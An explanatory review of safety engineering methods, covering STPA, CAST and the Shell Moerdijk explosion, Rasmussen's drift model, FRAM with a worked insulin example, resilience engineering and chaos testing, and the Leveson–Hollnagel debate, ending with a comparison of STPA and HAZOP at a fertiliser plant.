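In this example's small control structure, the controller can tell the doors to open, stop opening, close or stop closing. Because of the hazards, its process model must include whether the train is moving, whether it is aligned with a platform, whether there is an emergency, and whether anyone is in the doorway. The controller needs a source of feedback for each of these. If the proposed design has no way to detect a person in the doorway, the analysts can find the gap before anyone builds the doors.

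To find the unsafe control actions, Thomas lists the possible contexts for each command. Whether it is hazardous to open the doors depends on three conditions with two values each, which makes 2³ = 8 contexts. Five rows cover them all:

| Train | Emergency | Position | Is opening the doors hazardous? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | No | Any | Yes |
| Moving | Yes | Any | Yes |
| Stopped | Yes | Any | Only if the command comes too late |
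| Stopped | No | Away from a platform | Yes |
| Stopped | No | At a platform | No |

Failing to open the doors can also be hazardous. Whether someone is in the doorway matters here too, so there are 16 contexts. Thomas finds it hazardous not to open the doors when the train has stopped in an emergency, or when it is stopped at a platform with someone caught in the doorway.

Analysts have to decide some of these answers themselves, because the table does not settle them. If a fire breaks out on a moving train, opening the doors creates H-2 and keeping them shut creates H-3. Thomas classes opening them as hazardous and suggests changes outside the door controller: a way for passengers to move to the next car, and automatic braking to shorten the dangerous period. The table also permits opening the doors when a train has stopped in a tunnel during an emergency, which H-2 as written counts as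 a hazard, so the analysts would have to add an exception. Finding such conflicts early is one of the method's main benefits.

One unsafe control action is opening the doors while the train is moving. This could happen if the controller uses wheel speed to determine whether the train has stopped. On slippery rails, the wheels can lock under braking and slide. The sensor then correctly measures a wheel speed of zero while the train is still sliding along the platform. The process model changes to "stopped at a platform", the controller opens the doors, and a passenger leaning on them falls out. Leveson and Thomas describe the same problem for an aircraft's automatic brakes.

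No part has failed in this scenario, so better wheel-speed sensors would not help. A suitable requirement would be that the controller must not treat the train as stopped on the basis of wheel speed alone. Engineers could meet it by adding a radar that measures speed over the ground. They can trace the requirement back through the scenario and the unsafe command to H-2 and the injured passenger, so anyone who later proposes removing the radar to save money can see why it is there.

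If the radar wrongly detects movement during an emergency, the doors will stay shut, so the analysts have to repeat the third and fourth steps for the revised design. They also have to consider safe commands that have no effect. For example, the controller may correctly send the command to open the doors after a fire has cut the power to their motors, which is a reason to require a manual release.

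The same procedure works on larger systems, but it takes more effort. Thomas also analysed the command to close a nuclear plant's main steam isolation valve. The valve must close if a tube in the steam generator ruptures, because otherwise radioactive coolant can escape into the rest of the steam system. But closing the valve removes the reactor's normal cooling, which is hazardous when the backup cooling is inadequate. If a tube ruptures then, closing the valve and leaving it open are both hazardous.

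With k conditions of v values each, the number of contexts is vᵏ, so ten conditions with three values each produce 59,049. Thomas calls the basic procedure "brute-force" and proposes software that fills in the tables from rules. The software can cover every combination of the listed conditions, but Thomas acknowledges that the analyst must still list the relevant ones. If the analyst does not think to include emergencies as a condition, the table will not distinguish them from normal operation.

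### The Shell Moerdijk explosion

Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST) applies the same model after an accident. Investigators reconstruct the control structure, then analyse it from the physical process upwards. For each controller, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.

Leveson applied the method to the explosion at Shell's Dutch chemical plant in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*. On the evening of 3 June 2014, operators were restarting a two-reactor unit after replacing its catalyst pellets. They had to warm the pellets with ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that Shell believed could not react with them. Steady flows of nitrogen and ethylbenzene were supposed to keep every pellet wet so that the liquid would carry heat away.

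That evening the nitrogen flow was too low, and in the last hour the flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor twice fell almost to zero. Some pellets dried out. In the dry zones, the ethylbenzene reacted with barium chromate in the catalyst, and hot spots formed that the few temperature sensors did not detect. As the temperature rose, the ethylbenzene also began to react with copper oxide, which released gas.

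At about 22:16, the liquid in a separation vessel rose too high, and a safeguard closed the line to the flare, where the plant burns off surplus gas. This kept liquid out of the flare, but it also trapped the gas. The pressure relief valves could not release it fast enough because their designers had not expected the pressure to rise so quickly. At 22:48 the reactor exploded, and a separation vessel exploded 20 seconds later. Debris landed up to 800 metres away, and two workers suffered bruises and burns.

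Leveson argues that the protective devices worked as designed. The plant had to keep liquid out of the flare and also let gas into it, and the safeguard met one requirement by defeating the other, much as call waiting and call forwarding conflict on a telephone line. Her analysis contains one possible exception. The automatic system carried out a reset after an earlier alarm that night about a high liquid level, but it did not do so after the second alarm, and the line stayed closed. Investigators could not establish why the reset did not happen, but if its absence was a fault, one component did fail.

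The operators added heat by hand because the unit seemed to be warming too slowly, and they regarded the fluctuating readings as normal. Neither the panel operator nor the team leader had restarted this unit after a catalyst change, which happens only every three or four years. Shell had configured the control system for normal production, so it gave them little help and did not show how fast the temperature was rising. Their work instructions, which operators had written, were incomplete and partly wrong.

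Higher up, the crucial process model was decades out of date. The Dutch Safety Board found in *Explosies MSPO2 Shell Moerdijk* (2015) that Shell had heated ethylbenzene with an earlier catalyst to 130°C in 1977 and seen no reaction. The catalyst's composition later changed, and Shell's own policy called for a risk analysis of such changes, but nobody repeated the test. A runaway reaction at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, had also reached temperatures hundreds of degrees above the designers' estimate, but nobody revised the estimate. The regulators mostly checked that Shell had documented its procedures, and they thought well of the company.

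The Board held that the operators had reasons and the means to stop the process and were wrong to continue, but it also concluded that Shell had put them in a position where they could not foresee the consequences of their decisions. The second conclusion is closer to CAST, in which analysts ask why continuing seemed reasonable and leave blame to the courts. A Dutch court fined Shell 2.5 million euros for failing to prevent the explosion and for a separate breach of emissions limits (Meijer, 2019, *Dutch Court Orders Shell to Pay $2.8 mln Fine*).

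The case illustrates CAST well but is weak evidence that it finds more than other methods. Leveson worked from the Board's report and had to make assumptions about parts of Shell's organisation. The Board had already identified the untested catalyst, the neglected policy on changes and the missed lessons of Nanhai without using CAST. Her analysis mainly adds questions that the report leaves open, such as why the unit had no emergency stop button and who assigned inexperienced operators to the restart. Investigators using CAST from the start could have asked the people involved these questions.

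Leveson also writes that in STAMP all accidents have the same root cause: a control structure that was inadequate to prevent them. Because "control" covers everything from a valve to a company's culture, no accident could count against this statement. It is more useful as an instruction to keep investigating after finding the first cause than as a claim about why accidents happen.

### Leading indicators from design assumptions

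A leading indicator is a sign, before an accident happens, that risk is rising. Chemical companies often use leaks as leading indicators, but Leveson, in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, argues that leaks would not have revealed the growing risk behind the major accidents of recent decades. She proposes instead that the hazard analysis record the assumptions behind the design and that the plant's operator then check whether they still hold, because most accidents follow a change that has made one of them untrue.

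At Moerdijk, one such assumption was that ethylbenzene does not react with the catalyst. The indicator for it is any change in the catalyst's composition, and the response would be to repeat the 1977 test before using the new pellets. Another assumption was that experienced operators would handle restarts, as Shell's safety report of 2000 required. Someone could have checked this against the staff rota before each restart. The train door example assumes that "aligned with a platform" is true of every door, which may no longer hold if the operator moves the trains to a line with shorter platforms.

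These indicators are more specific than a count of leaks, and staff can use them to decide what to do when one changes. But people can only monitor assumptions they have recognised. Shell had tested its belief about the catalyst once, so an analyst could have found it in the records, but other beliefs seem too obvious for anyone to write down. An indicator also achieves nothing unless someone acts on it. The runaway in Nanhai was a much stronger warning than a change in a supplier's recipe, and Shell did not act on it adequately.

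### Risk without probabilities

STPA does not estimate how likely a loss is. Leveson and Thomas describe it as a worst-case method and tell analysts to list an unsafe control action even if a backup would usually prevent harm. Analysts can rank their findings by severity of loss, but they cannot use STPA to show that an aircraft meets its numerical safety target. It also gives them no figure for comparing two safety measures when they can afford only one.

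Leveson replies that the missing numbers would be misleading. A failure probability makes sense for a part that breaks at random, but she argues that software and human decisions do not fail at random. The lander's software would have made the same mistake every time it received the same signals. STAMP therefore defines risk by how well the controls can enforce the safety constraints, rather than by the probability and severity of failures.

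Moerdijk shows the appeal of this definition. Shell's designers thought a violent runaway was impossible, so a calculation based on their beliefs would have put its probability at zero. An analyst who asked what would stop a runaway, whatever its cause, would have found too few temperature sensors, undersized relief valves and no emergency stop. But to size the relief valves properly, an engineer would have needed to know how fast the pressure could rise, which depended on the chemistry that nobody had tested.

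The definition is an inadequate replacement for probability. It has no unit of measurement, so two assessors may disagree about how powerful a set of controls is and have no agreed way to settle it. It also leaves out how often the controls have to work. Suppose two level crossings have identical barriers and lights, but one has a hundred trains a day and the other has one a week. Their controls are equally powerful, but more people will probably die at the busy crossing.

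The argument against probabilities for software is also too sweeping. A program's response to a given input may be fixed, but the inputs vary, and engineers can estimate how often those that cause failures occur. Knight and Leveson did this themselves in their experiment on N-version programming. The difficulties are that very low failure rates take too long to measure and that a test based on a wrong requirement measures the wrong thing. Engineers can reasonably use STPA to find scenarios and then estimate probabilities for those where they have data, such as the failure of a door sensor.

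### Whose losses, and which system?

STPA begins with a list of losses that someone has to choose. Thomas does not count doors staying shut at a routine stop as hazardous, because passengers' inconvenience is not among his losses. If it were, the same behaviour would be an unsafe control action. Leveson and Thomas allow any stakeholder to add an unacceptable loss and say that the list can be revised as the work proceeds. This handles omissions well, but not conflicts of interest. After the Iberian blackout, the grid operator and the power companies could each have listed the losses they cared about, but they would still have disagreed about who should pay for voltage control.

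The analyst must also draw a boundary around the system. Leveson and Thomas recommend including whatever the designers have some control over, which is practical because there is little point in finding hazards that nobody involved can remove. But some hazards arise between systems with different owners. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while its engine was off. When the cars travelled on a ferry, its motion set off the devices, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. Ferries would probably have been outside the rental company's boundary, and the ferry operator had no control over the design of the cars.

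### Does STPA still divide the system?

Leveson says that traditional hazard analysis fails because it divides a system into parts. STPA also divides a system, into controllers whose control actions the analyst examines one at a time. She argues that this division is different because STPA starts with hazards of the whole system and keeps every controller connected to its process and its feedback. The distinction is fair, because the sliding train wheels lead to a hazard only through the link between sensor and controller, and the analyst examines that link.

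But STPA also simplifies the system, which can hide interactions. Analysts start by treating two or three pilots as a single "flight crew" and many devices as "aircraft automation", and add detail later. This is safe only if the rest of the system depends on each group in a fairly simple way, which is close to Simon's condition of near-decomposability. Two actions by different controllers may also be dangerous only in combination. STPA can capture this only if the analyst includes one action in the context of the other.

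The control structure also leaves out most physical relationships. Leveson and Thomas acknowledge that it does not usually show how close components are to each other or how a fire would spread. An analyst could therefore miss a flood that submerges both cooling pumps, although fault tree analysis has a standard way to include such shared causes. At Moerdijk, the explosions disabled three remote-controlled containment valves. Workers could have used hand-operated valves instead, but the fire kept them away for hours. A map of the plant would have shown this danger more readily than a diagram of commands and feedback.

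STPA divides a system by its lines of control, which can reveal dangers that are easy to miss in a list of components. Its usefulness therefore does not show that complex systems resist analysis by parts. The approach fits best where somebody has clear authority to give commands. Where people mostly adjust to one another, as on a busy hospital ward, it is harder to say who controls whom. An analyst may then learn more from Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which aims to trace how ordinary variation in one task affects the next.

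## Everyday variation, drift and resilience

Small changes that each look sensible at the time can make a way of working dangerous. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer, explained many large accidents this way in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He began with control systems for hazardous plants, but accident records kept drawing his attention to the next level up, to operators, then managers, then lawmakers. Like Leveson, whom he influenced, he treated safety as a control problem, and he was especially interested in why controls that once worked stop working.

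### Drift towards the boundary

Rasmussen pictured all the ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. Beyond one, the company fails financially; beyond another, the workload is more than people will accept; and beyond the third, the work is no longer safe. He compared the small variations in how people work to the random motion of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs and staff look for easier methods, and both pressures tend to make practice drift towards the safety boundary, even if nobody decides to take more risk.

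Alaska Airlines' maintenance of its MD-80 aircraft fits this pattern of drift. In 1985 the airline greased each aircraft's tailplane adjustment screw about every 700 flight hours. It lengthened the interval in several steps, to about 2,550 hours by 1996. In January 2000 the worn threads of the nut on one aircraft's screw gave way, and the aircraft crashed off California, killing all 88 people on board. US investigators blamed insufficient lubrication and named the longer interval, which the regulator had accepted, as a contributing cause.

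Rasmussen's example is the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in March 1987 with its bow doors open. It capsized within minutes and 193 people died. The crewman who should have closed the doors was asleep. Rasmussen's diagram of the accident also shows that the shipyard had added heavy equipment, lorries routinely carried excess loads, the company had moved the ship to a route with a different type of berth, and managers pressed for quick departures. People in each department were trying to keep costs down, and none of them could see how their decisions would combine.

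Backup safeguards can hide such a drift. Suppose a plant has ten dangerous disturbances a year and three independent safeguards that each fail one time in a hundred. On average, it would have an accident once in 100,000 years. If managers let two of the safeguards lapse, it would have one every ten years. The risk is now 10,000 times higher, but about nine years in ten still pass without an accident, so the managers see little in the plant's record to worry them.

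Rasmussen did not think that stricter obedience to rules would solve the problem. People write instructions for one task at a time, but workers usually have several to do at once, which is why civil servants can strike by following every rule. After an accident, investigators can easily find someone who broke a rule, but they could often have found the same violation on a day when nothing went wrong.

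He also had doubts about wider safety margins, because people may use up the extra margin, for example by driving faster in a car with better brakes. Safety campaigns counter cost pressure only while they continue. He preferred to show people where the boundary is and let them practise working near it. For the ferry, this could have been as simple as a light on the bridge showing whether the bow doors were closed.

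The evidence for drift as a general law is weaker than these cases suggest. Rasmussen based the idea largely on accidents, and an investigator who looks back from an accident will usually find some earlier change that made it more likely. Many companies cut costs for decades without a disaster. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* describes a computer simulation that reproduces the drift, but its equations are based on Rasmussen's ideas, so it shows only that those ideas are consistent, not that companies behave this way. A better test would track a measure such as maintenance intervals in many companies and compare those that later had accidents with those that did not.

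### The Functional Resonance Analysis Method

Rasmussen's model explains why working practice changes, but an analyst also needs a way to describe current practice. The Danish psychologist Erik Hollnagel developed the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) for this purpose. It is based on the idea that work goes well and badly for much the same reasons (Hollnagel, 2018). Procedures never cover every situation, so people adjust to the time, tools and information they have. These adjustments are approximate but usually good enough. Occasionally several coincide and produce an effect out of proportion to any one of them. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, after the way small, well-timed pushes can make a swing go high.

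The method has four steps:

1. The analysts describe the functions that make up the activity, such as "to start a pump", as people actually carry them out.
2. They describe how the output of each function can vary.
3. They choose a particular situation and look for ways in which the variations could combine.
4. They propose ways to monitor and manage the variation. Hollnagel (2017), in *FRAM*, lists indicators, barriers and changes to the design.

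A function can have up to six aspects. The table shows them for a nurse giving a patient insulin before lunch.

| Aspect | Meaning | "To give the insulin" |
|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | Blood sugar reading |
| Output | What the function produces | Insulin given |
| Precondition | What must be true before it starts | Patient's identity confirmed |
| Resource | What it needs or uses up while it runs | Insulin, a nurse |
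| Control | What guides or regulates it | Dosing chart |
| Time | When it should happen, or for how long | Planned lunchtime |

Two functions are coupled when the output of one is an input, precondition, resource, control or time of the other. These links follow from the descriptions of the functions, so the analyst does not draw them directly. Hollnagel's free software marks any aspect that has no source or destination. To limit the model's size, the analyst can declare some functions to be background, which means they stay constant during the period under study. The dosing chart, for example, comes from a background function, "to write the dosing chart". The analyst assumes that the chart will not change during that period, but not that it is correct.

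Hollnagel suggests a simple description of variation that records whether an output comes too early, on time, too late or not at all, and whether it is precise, acceptable or imprecise. The next person needs time to interpret or check an imprecise output. The default assumption in FRAM is that technology varies little, people vary a lot and quickly, and organisations vary a lot but slowly.

### A worked example: insulin before lunch

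Fast-acting insulin lowers blood sugar, so a patient who has had an injection needs to eat soon afterwards. The model has four main functions: measuring blood sugar, giving insulin, serving lunch and eating lunch. The blood sugar reading is the input for giving insulin. Eating lunch has the meal at the bedside as its input and the injection as a precondition.

Suppose the ward plans to inject the insulin at 11:50 and serve lunch at 12:00. On a busy day the nurse starts the round 15 minutes early to be sure of finishing it. The kitchen is 20 minutes late. The patient cannot cut up food alone and waits 15 minutes for help. Suppose also that this patient can safely wait up to 45 minutes between the injection and the meal. (All the figures are invented.)

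| What varies | Wait between injection and eating |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 minutes |
| The nurse starts early | 25 minutes |
| Lunch arrives late | 30 minutes |
| The patient waits for help | 25 minutes |
| Any two of these | 40 to 45 minutes |
| All three | 60 minutes |

The patient is unsafe only when all three of these variations occur together. Everyone has behaved reasonably, and an incident reporting system would have recorded nothing on the days when only one or two occurred.

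The variations may also have a common source. If each occurs independently on one day in ten, all three coincide on one day in 1,000. But suppose the ward is short of staff one day in ten, and that on those days the nurse starts early half the time and the patient waits for help half the time. If both still happen on one day in ten overall, and staffing is the only link between the variations, all three coincide on about one day in 360. FRAM is mainly a qualitative method, so it would not produce this figure, but interviews with the staff could reveal the link.

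The delays can amplify each other as well as add up. If the nurse has to stop and treat this patient for low blood sugar, other patients who have already had their insulin will wait longer for help with their lunch.

The ward could tell nurses to inject only once the lunch trolley has arrived. In the model, the trolley's arrival becomes another precondition for giving the insulin, so an early round or a late kitchen can no longer lengthen the wait for food after an injection. But if twelve patients need injections and each takes three minutes, the last patient either waits more than half an hour while lunch gets cold or eats before having any insulin. The ward might do better to keep snacks at the bedside as a barrier and record the wait between injection and meal as an indicator.

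An analyst using STPA could find the same danger by asking when it would be unsafe to give the insulin too early. FRAM is useful mainly because it makes the analyst find out how nurses, kitchen staff and patients actually behave. Hollnagel goes too far when he writes that the method itself ensures a complete model. The software can detect an unconnected part of what the analysts have described, but not a function that nobody mentioned. If a porter sometimes takes patients for an X-ray just before lunch, the model above would leave this out and still pass every check.

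### Safety-I and Safety-II

FRAM belongs to resilience engineering. *Debates and politics in safety science* (Haavik, 2021) describes this as a school of safety research developed by Hollnagel, David Woods, Sidney Dekker and others. Its members want to know how people keep systems working under conditions the designers did not foresee. Hollnagel's definition of resilient performance also covers expected conditions, and so includes robustness.

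*From Safety-I to Safety-II* (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015) contrasts two ideas of safety. Under Safety-I, a system is safe if as few things as possible go wrong, so investigators look for the causes of failures and managers treat variation in how people work as a threat. Safety-II defines a safe system as one where as many things as possible go right. Investigators therefore study ordinary work, and managers accept variation as unavoidable and often useful. If a task fails once in 10,000 attempts, a Safety-I investigator studies the one failure and ignores the 9,999 successes, which could show how people normally deal with the same difficulties.

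Hollnagel, in *Safety-II in practice*, breaks resilient performance down into four potentials:

- Respond: knowing what to do when something happens, and being able to do it.
- Monitor: knowing what to look for, both in the system's own performance and in its surroundings.
- Learn: drawing the right lessons from experience, including from work that went well.
- Anticipate: considering changes and threats further in the future.

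The potentials depend on each other. On the insulin ward, recording the waits before lunch is monitoring, but it only helps if a nurse can respond to a long wait by offering a snack. If the hospital plans to move its kitchen to another site, anticipation would mean asking before the move how it will affect mealtimes.

### Graceful extensibility

*The Theory of Graceful Extensibility* (David Woods, 2018) defines graceful extensibility as a system's ability to extend its capacity when unexpected demands push it to its limits. A brittle system lacks this ability, so it works well up to its limit and then collapses suddenly. Every team or machine has a limited capacity to adapt, and Woods calls the approach to that limit saturation. Since no unit can avoid saturation indefinitely, a network of units stays safe only if neighbouring units detect when one is close to saturation and lend it some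 of their own capacity.

Queues show why the limit can arrive so suddenly. If patients arrive at random and one doctor treats them for 15 minutes on average, with treatment times varying at random, a standard formula gives the average wait:

average wait = 15 minutes × ρ/(1 − ρ)

Here ρ is the share of time that the doctor is busy. A manager who raises it from 80% to 95% gains less than a fifth in output, but the average wait grows from an hour to 4 hours and 45 minutes. If a neighbouring department lends a second doctor who works from the same queue, the average wait at the higher demand falls to less than five minutes. The department can only do this if it has a doctor to spare, and efficiency drives tend to remove such reserves.

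Graceful extensibility conflicts with the cost pressure in Rasmussen's model because it requires spare capacity, which looks like waste on an ordinary day. A hospital cannot use Woods's theory to work out how much spare capacity to keep. Some surprises, such as a fire in the pharmacy, also require help that extra doctors cannot give.

### Breaking live services on purpose

Software companies have turned some of these ideas into routine practice. Netflix runs its video streaming service on thousands of servers rented from Amazon. Its engineers wrote a program called Chaos Monkey that shuts down randomly chosen servers in the live service during working hours, when engineers are there to deal with any trouble. Every team knows its servers may be shut down on any weekday, so each has a strong reason to build software that keeps working when they are.

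*Chaos Engineering* (2016), by Basiri, Behnam and colleagues, describes how Netflix runs such tests as experiments. Engineers choose a measure of normal service, such as how many people start a video each second. They predict that a particular fault will not change it, then introduce the fault and compare the affected users with a control group. Larger exercises move all traffic away from a region. Engineers limit how many customers are exposed and stop the experiment if service deteriorates too far.

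Netflix had a real test in September 2014, when Amazon restarted many of its servers at short notice to fix a security flaw. Netflix's engineers reported in *A State of Xen* (2014) that 218 of more than 2,700 database servers restarted and 22 of them did not come back. Software replaced the missing servers automatically, and customers lost no service. This is good evidence that the practice prepares a company for losing servers, but weaker evidence of resilience to the unforeseen, because Netflix had practised losing servers.

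Fault injection does help with the hidden decay that Rasmussen described. A failed backup has no visible effect until someone needs it, and fault injection creates that need when engineers are ready. It also tests the parts together under real traffic, so it can reveal interactions that tests of single components would miss.

Experimenting on a live system suits video streaming because a failed experiment interrupts a viewer for a few seconds. A hospital cannot switch off a ventilator to see what the staff will do. It can run unannounced drills with a mannequin or test its emergency generator on schedule, but these tests will be less realistic than Netflix's experiments.

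### Measuring resilience

Engineers can measure how well a system came through a particular disturbance. Bruneau, Chang and colleagues (2003) proposed a formula for earthquakes in *A Framework to Quantitatively Assess and Enhance the Seismic Resilience of Communities*. If Q(t) is the quality of a service at time t, as a percentage of normal, then the loss from the start of the disturbance t₀ to full recovery t₁ is

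∫ (100 − Q(t)) dt, taken from t₀ to t₁.

Suppose a hospital's power supply drops to 40% and recovers steadily over 10 hours. The loss is ½ × 60 × 10 = 300 percentage-point hours. A drop to 70% with a steady 20-hour recovery gives the same loss, ½ × 30 × 20 = 300, though the hospital might be able to keep its operating theatres open only in the second case. The formula also doesn't measure how the hospital would cope with a flood.

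Hollnagel's Resilience Assessment Grid is meant to assess an organisation before anything happens. Staff answer questions about each of the four potentials, such as how often they revise the list of events they are ready for, and rate the answers from deficient to excellent. He intends the ratings to track one organisation over time, not to rank organisations. Published applications tend to report the scores and the discussions they prompted. To validate the grid, researchers would have to score many wards and check whether the higher-scoring wards coped better with later surprises.

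Hospitals have tested one way to improve the potentials to monitor and respond, although not as a test of resilience engineering. Hillman, Chen and colleagues (*Introduction of the Medical Emergency Team (MET) System*, 2005) randomly assigned 23 Australian hospitals either to introduce teams that ward staff could call as soon as a patient showed certain warning signs, or to continue as before. Staff made 8.7 emergency calls per 1,000 admissions in the hospitals with the new teams, compared with 3.1 in the others. But the combined rate of cardiac arrests, unexpected deaths and unplanned transfers to intensive care was 5.3 per 1,000 admissions with the teams and 5.9 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

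A later, more favourable review, *Rapid Response Systems* (Maharaj, Raffaele and Wendon, 2015), pooled 29 studies and found that adult hospital mortality was 13% lower with such teams. Most of those studies compared hospitals before and after introducing the teams, so other improvements in care may explain part of the difference. The teams probably help, but the earlier trial shows that an organisation can respond much more often without a clear gain in safety.

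The evidence on whole programmes is thinner. *From HRO to HRE* (2026), an article on patient safety, reports that more health care organisations are open to the newer approach but that a gap remains in putting it into practice. FRAM's supporters describe similar difficulties. Sujan and Lounsbury, in *Maximizing the Impact of the FRAM*, write that users struggle to turn findings into actions, that the method has no clear link to risks, and that staff sometimes feel they already do what the analysts recommend. Slater, in *A Standardised Reporting System for FRAM*, calls the method underused and proposes a standard report format. A manager with a limited budget would want to know how much harm FRAM prevents, though none of these difficulties shows that it is wrong about how work happens.

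### Leveson's critique and the replies

Leveson (2020), in *Safety III*, criticises both Safety-II and FRAM. Her most basic complaint is that Safety-I is a straw man. Hollnagel describes existing safety management as reactive, but engineers have analysed hazards before accidents for at least 70 years, and hospitals do not wait for an outbreak before sterilising their instruments. She also writes that in 40 years she has not met an engineer who believed that designers can foresee everything.

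Leveson is right that established safety engineering is not mainly reactive. Fault trees, FMEA and HAZOP all exist to find problems in advance. But Hollnagel's description of how engineers explain accidents is closer to the truth. A table in *Safety-III*, a later paper on health care (Leveson, 2026), shows standard safety engineering attributing hazards to linear chains of failure events and investigators looking for a root cause. This is much like Hollnagel's account of Safety-I, and Leveson has spent much of her career criticising this approach.

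Leveson also objects to Hollnagel's definition of safety by how many things go right. A chemical plant can meet its production quota every day while polluting its surroundings every day, so "going right" needs a more specific meaning before anyone can use it to manage safety. She prefers to start from losses and hazards. Hollnagel's definition is indeed too vague for an engineer to know which successes matter.

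Her warning about learning from success is more debatable. She argues that long success makes people overconfident, and that a procedure that has worked so far may be unsafe in new conditions. The ferry company had a misleading success of this kind in 1983, when a sister ship of the Herald sailed safely with its bow doors open because the crewman responsible was asleep. A count of safe arrivals would have included that voyage. But an observer who studied how crews actually prepared for departure could have noticed that captains assumed the doors were closed unless someone told them otherwise. Studying ordinary work can therefore reveal a danger before it causes an accident, if the observer knows which hazard to look for.

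Her main technical objection is that FRAM only describes a system. It produces what engineers call a specification, which another method would then have to analyse. She finds it almost identical to SADT, a diagramming technique from the 1960s that engineers used for fairly simple business processes. Hollnagel says such systems cannot be decomposed, but she points out that FRAM itself uses analytic decomposition, because it divides an activity into functions and specifies the links between them.

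Hollnagel had already argued in his 2018 guide that other methods come with a built-in model of how accidents happen and force every case into it, whereas FRAM models the activity without assuming how accidents happen. Leveson replies that his four principles are themselves a model of how things happen. Her argument is stronger, because an analyst who looks for combinations of everyday adjustments has already assumed that accidents come from them. She is also right that FRAM decomposes the system. In the insulin example, the analyst first separated four functions and then worked out their combined effect. Like STPA, FRAM divides the system differently and pays more attention to the links between the parts.

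FRAM does include some analysis. In its third step, the analyst works out how variations combine in a particular situation, but this depends heavily on the analyst's judgement. Slater (2025), in *Review of "Semantical Challenges in FRAM While Developing the FRAMifier"*, discusses a new modelling tool that is meant to enforce consistent rules. Its developers found that users still lack settled ways to compute aspects and represent time. The uncertainty about time is a serious gap because FRAM is used to look for things that happen too early or too late.

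The two also disagree about causes. Hollnagel writes that functional resonance explains outcomes that are "non-causal (emergent) and non-linear (disproportionate)". Leveson replies that variation is a cause like any other, and that FRAM still describes a chain of events leading to a loss. They disagree partly because Hollnagel uses "non-linear" for an effect out of proportion to its causes, while Leveson uses "linear" for events in sequence. The low blood sugar in the example was non-linear in Hollnagel's sense, since three harmless variations together crossed a threshold. But those variations were ordinary causes, so "non-causal" is a mistake, though FRAM does not depend on that claim.

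Leveson is more convincing when she says that everyday adjustment cannot explain all accidents. Corrosion that weakens a tank is not an adjustment, nor is a brake fluid leak. Hollnagel's guide allows for worn parts and poor maintenance as sources of variation, but by default it treats technology as stable. FRAM is therefore a poor choice where the main danger is in the hardware or software.

Leveson also writes that she could find no published FRAM example of a complex real system. This is an overstatement, since *Practice*, a page on the FRAM community's website, lists Woltjer's 2007 analysis of the Alaska Airlines crash among other aviation studies. However, analysing a known accident does not show that the method would have found the danger beforehand. Leveson adds that she has no experience with FRAM and cannot evaluate it, which is hard to reconcile with the confidence of her other judgements.

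Hollnagel does not seem to have answered her point by point. *From Safety to Safely* (Hollnagel, 2025) proposes replacing the noun "safety" with the adverb "safely", to describe how things are done. This moves attention from counting outcomes to how people work, but someone still has to say which outcomes make the work unsafe.

Others have been more willing to combine the approaches. In *Resilience Engineering concepts, Safety-II language, FRAM practice, and co-creating communities*, Sujan, Lounsbury and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast with Safety-I is contested but say it has helped clinicians and policymakers think differently about patient safety. In *A risk science perspective on the discussion concerning Safety I, Safety II*, Aven (2022) argues that the literature on all three approaches pays too little attention to risk, and that risk analysis could help people decide which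 approach suits a given case. In the insulin ward, for example, analysts can use FRAM to find the combination of delays, but managers also need to know how often it occurs before they can decide whether to hire another nurse.

Leveson and resilience engineers differ more deeply over where safety should come from. As Surfing Complexity's *safe by design* (2020) describes it, Leveson holds that the design should make the system safe, so an accident is evidence of a design error. Resilience engineers expect every system to meet situations its design does not fit, and rely more on people to adapt. Leveson's counterexample is Bhopal, the Indian pesticide plant where a gas leak killed thousands of people in 1984. She argues that no operator on duty that night could have adapted well enough to prevent the disaster. To save money, the company had halved the maintenance and operating staff and turned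 off a refrigeration unit, and the equipment meant to neutralise or burn escaping gas was out of service.

This is a strong argument against relying on front-line staff, but a weaker one against resilience engineering as a whole, because Hollnagel's four potentials also apply to companies. An audit two years before the Bhopal accident had listed the plant's deficiencies, and the company did not correct them. Rasmussen counted Bhopal among the accidents whose conditions had built up over time under cost pressure. Better design could have made the plant less dangerous, but its managers had also switched off or neglected safeguards that the designers had provided.

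## How well the analysis methods find hazards

Leveson and Hollnagel defend their methods mostly by argument and by explaining past accidents. Researchers can test a method more directly by giving a design to analysts who do not know what later went wrong and checking whether they find the flaw. They can also compare two methods on the same system, or ask several people to apply one method and see whether they agree. Researchers have tested STPA in all three ways, though most of the tests were small and only a few included FRAM.

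### The fertiliser-plant comparison

The most informative test compared STPA with HAZOP, the guideword method. Kamran Jamal and colleagues published it in 2022, and Leveson calls it the most scientific comparison of the two. They studied a fertiliser plant's carbon dioxide removal unit, which has both automatic and human controls.

A HAZOP team examined the unit before it went into operation. Facilitators with decades of experience led specialists from several disciplines, and independent reviewers checked the results for gaps. The team produced 436 actions, mostly about interlocks, alarms, procedures and conditions such as "no flow". The plant later had a hydrogen fire, partly because there was no requirement to cut off the seal gas when a reactor called the methanator shut down. (Seal gas stops leaks around a rotating shaft.) The HAZOP had not identified the need for this requirement.

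After the fire, a second team applied STPA to the same unit. It included experts with more than ten years' experience with the method, but nobody had told them about the fire, its causes or the repairs. They had only the general design information that existed before the unit started up, and answers to their questions came from the same material. The team had less than half as many people as the HAZOP team, took less than half the time and knew the plant less well. It still identified the causes of the fire and the corrective actions the plant needed.

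Both teams found physical problems such as a blocked valve. According to Leveson, the HAZOP team did not adequately consider missing or unsafe logic in the automatic controllers, missing feedback, or operators' mistaken assumptions about the automation. The team also neglected conflicts between controllers, where the same condition might trigger an automatic shutdown downstream and lead an operator to open a valve by hand.

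The difference makes sense given how the methods work. A HAZOP team looks for deviations from what the designers intended, but here the intended design was incomplete. In STPA, analysts ask when it would be hazardous not to give a command, which leads them quite directly to a missing cutoff.

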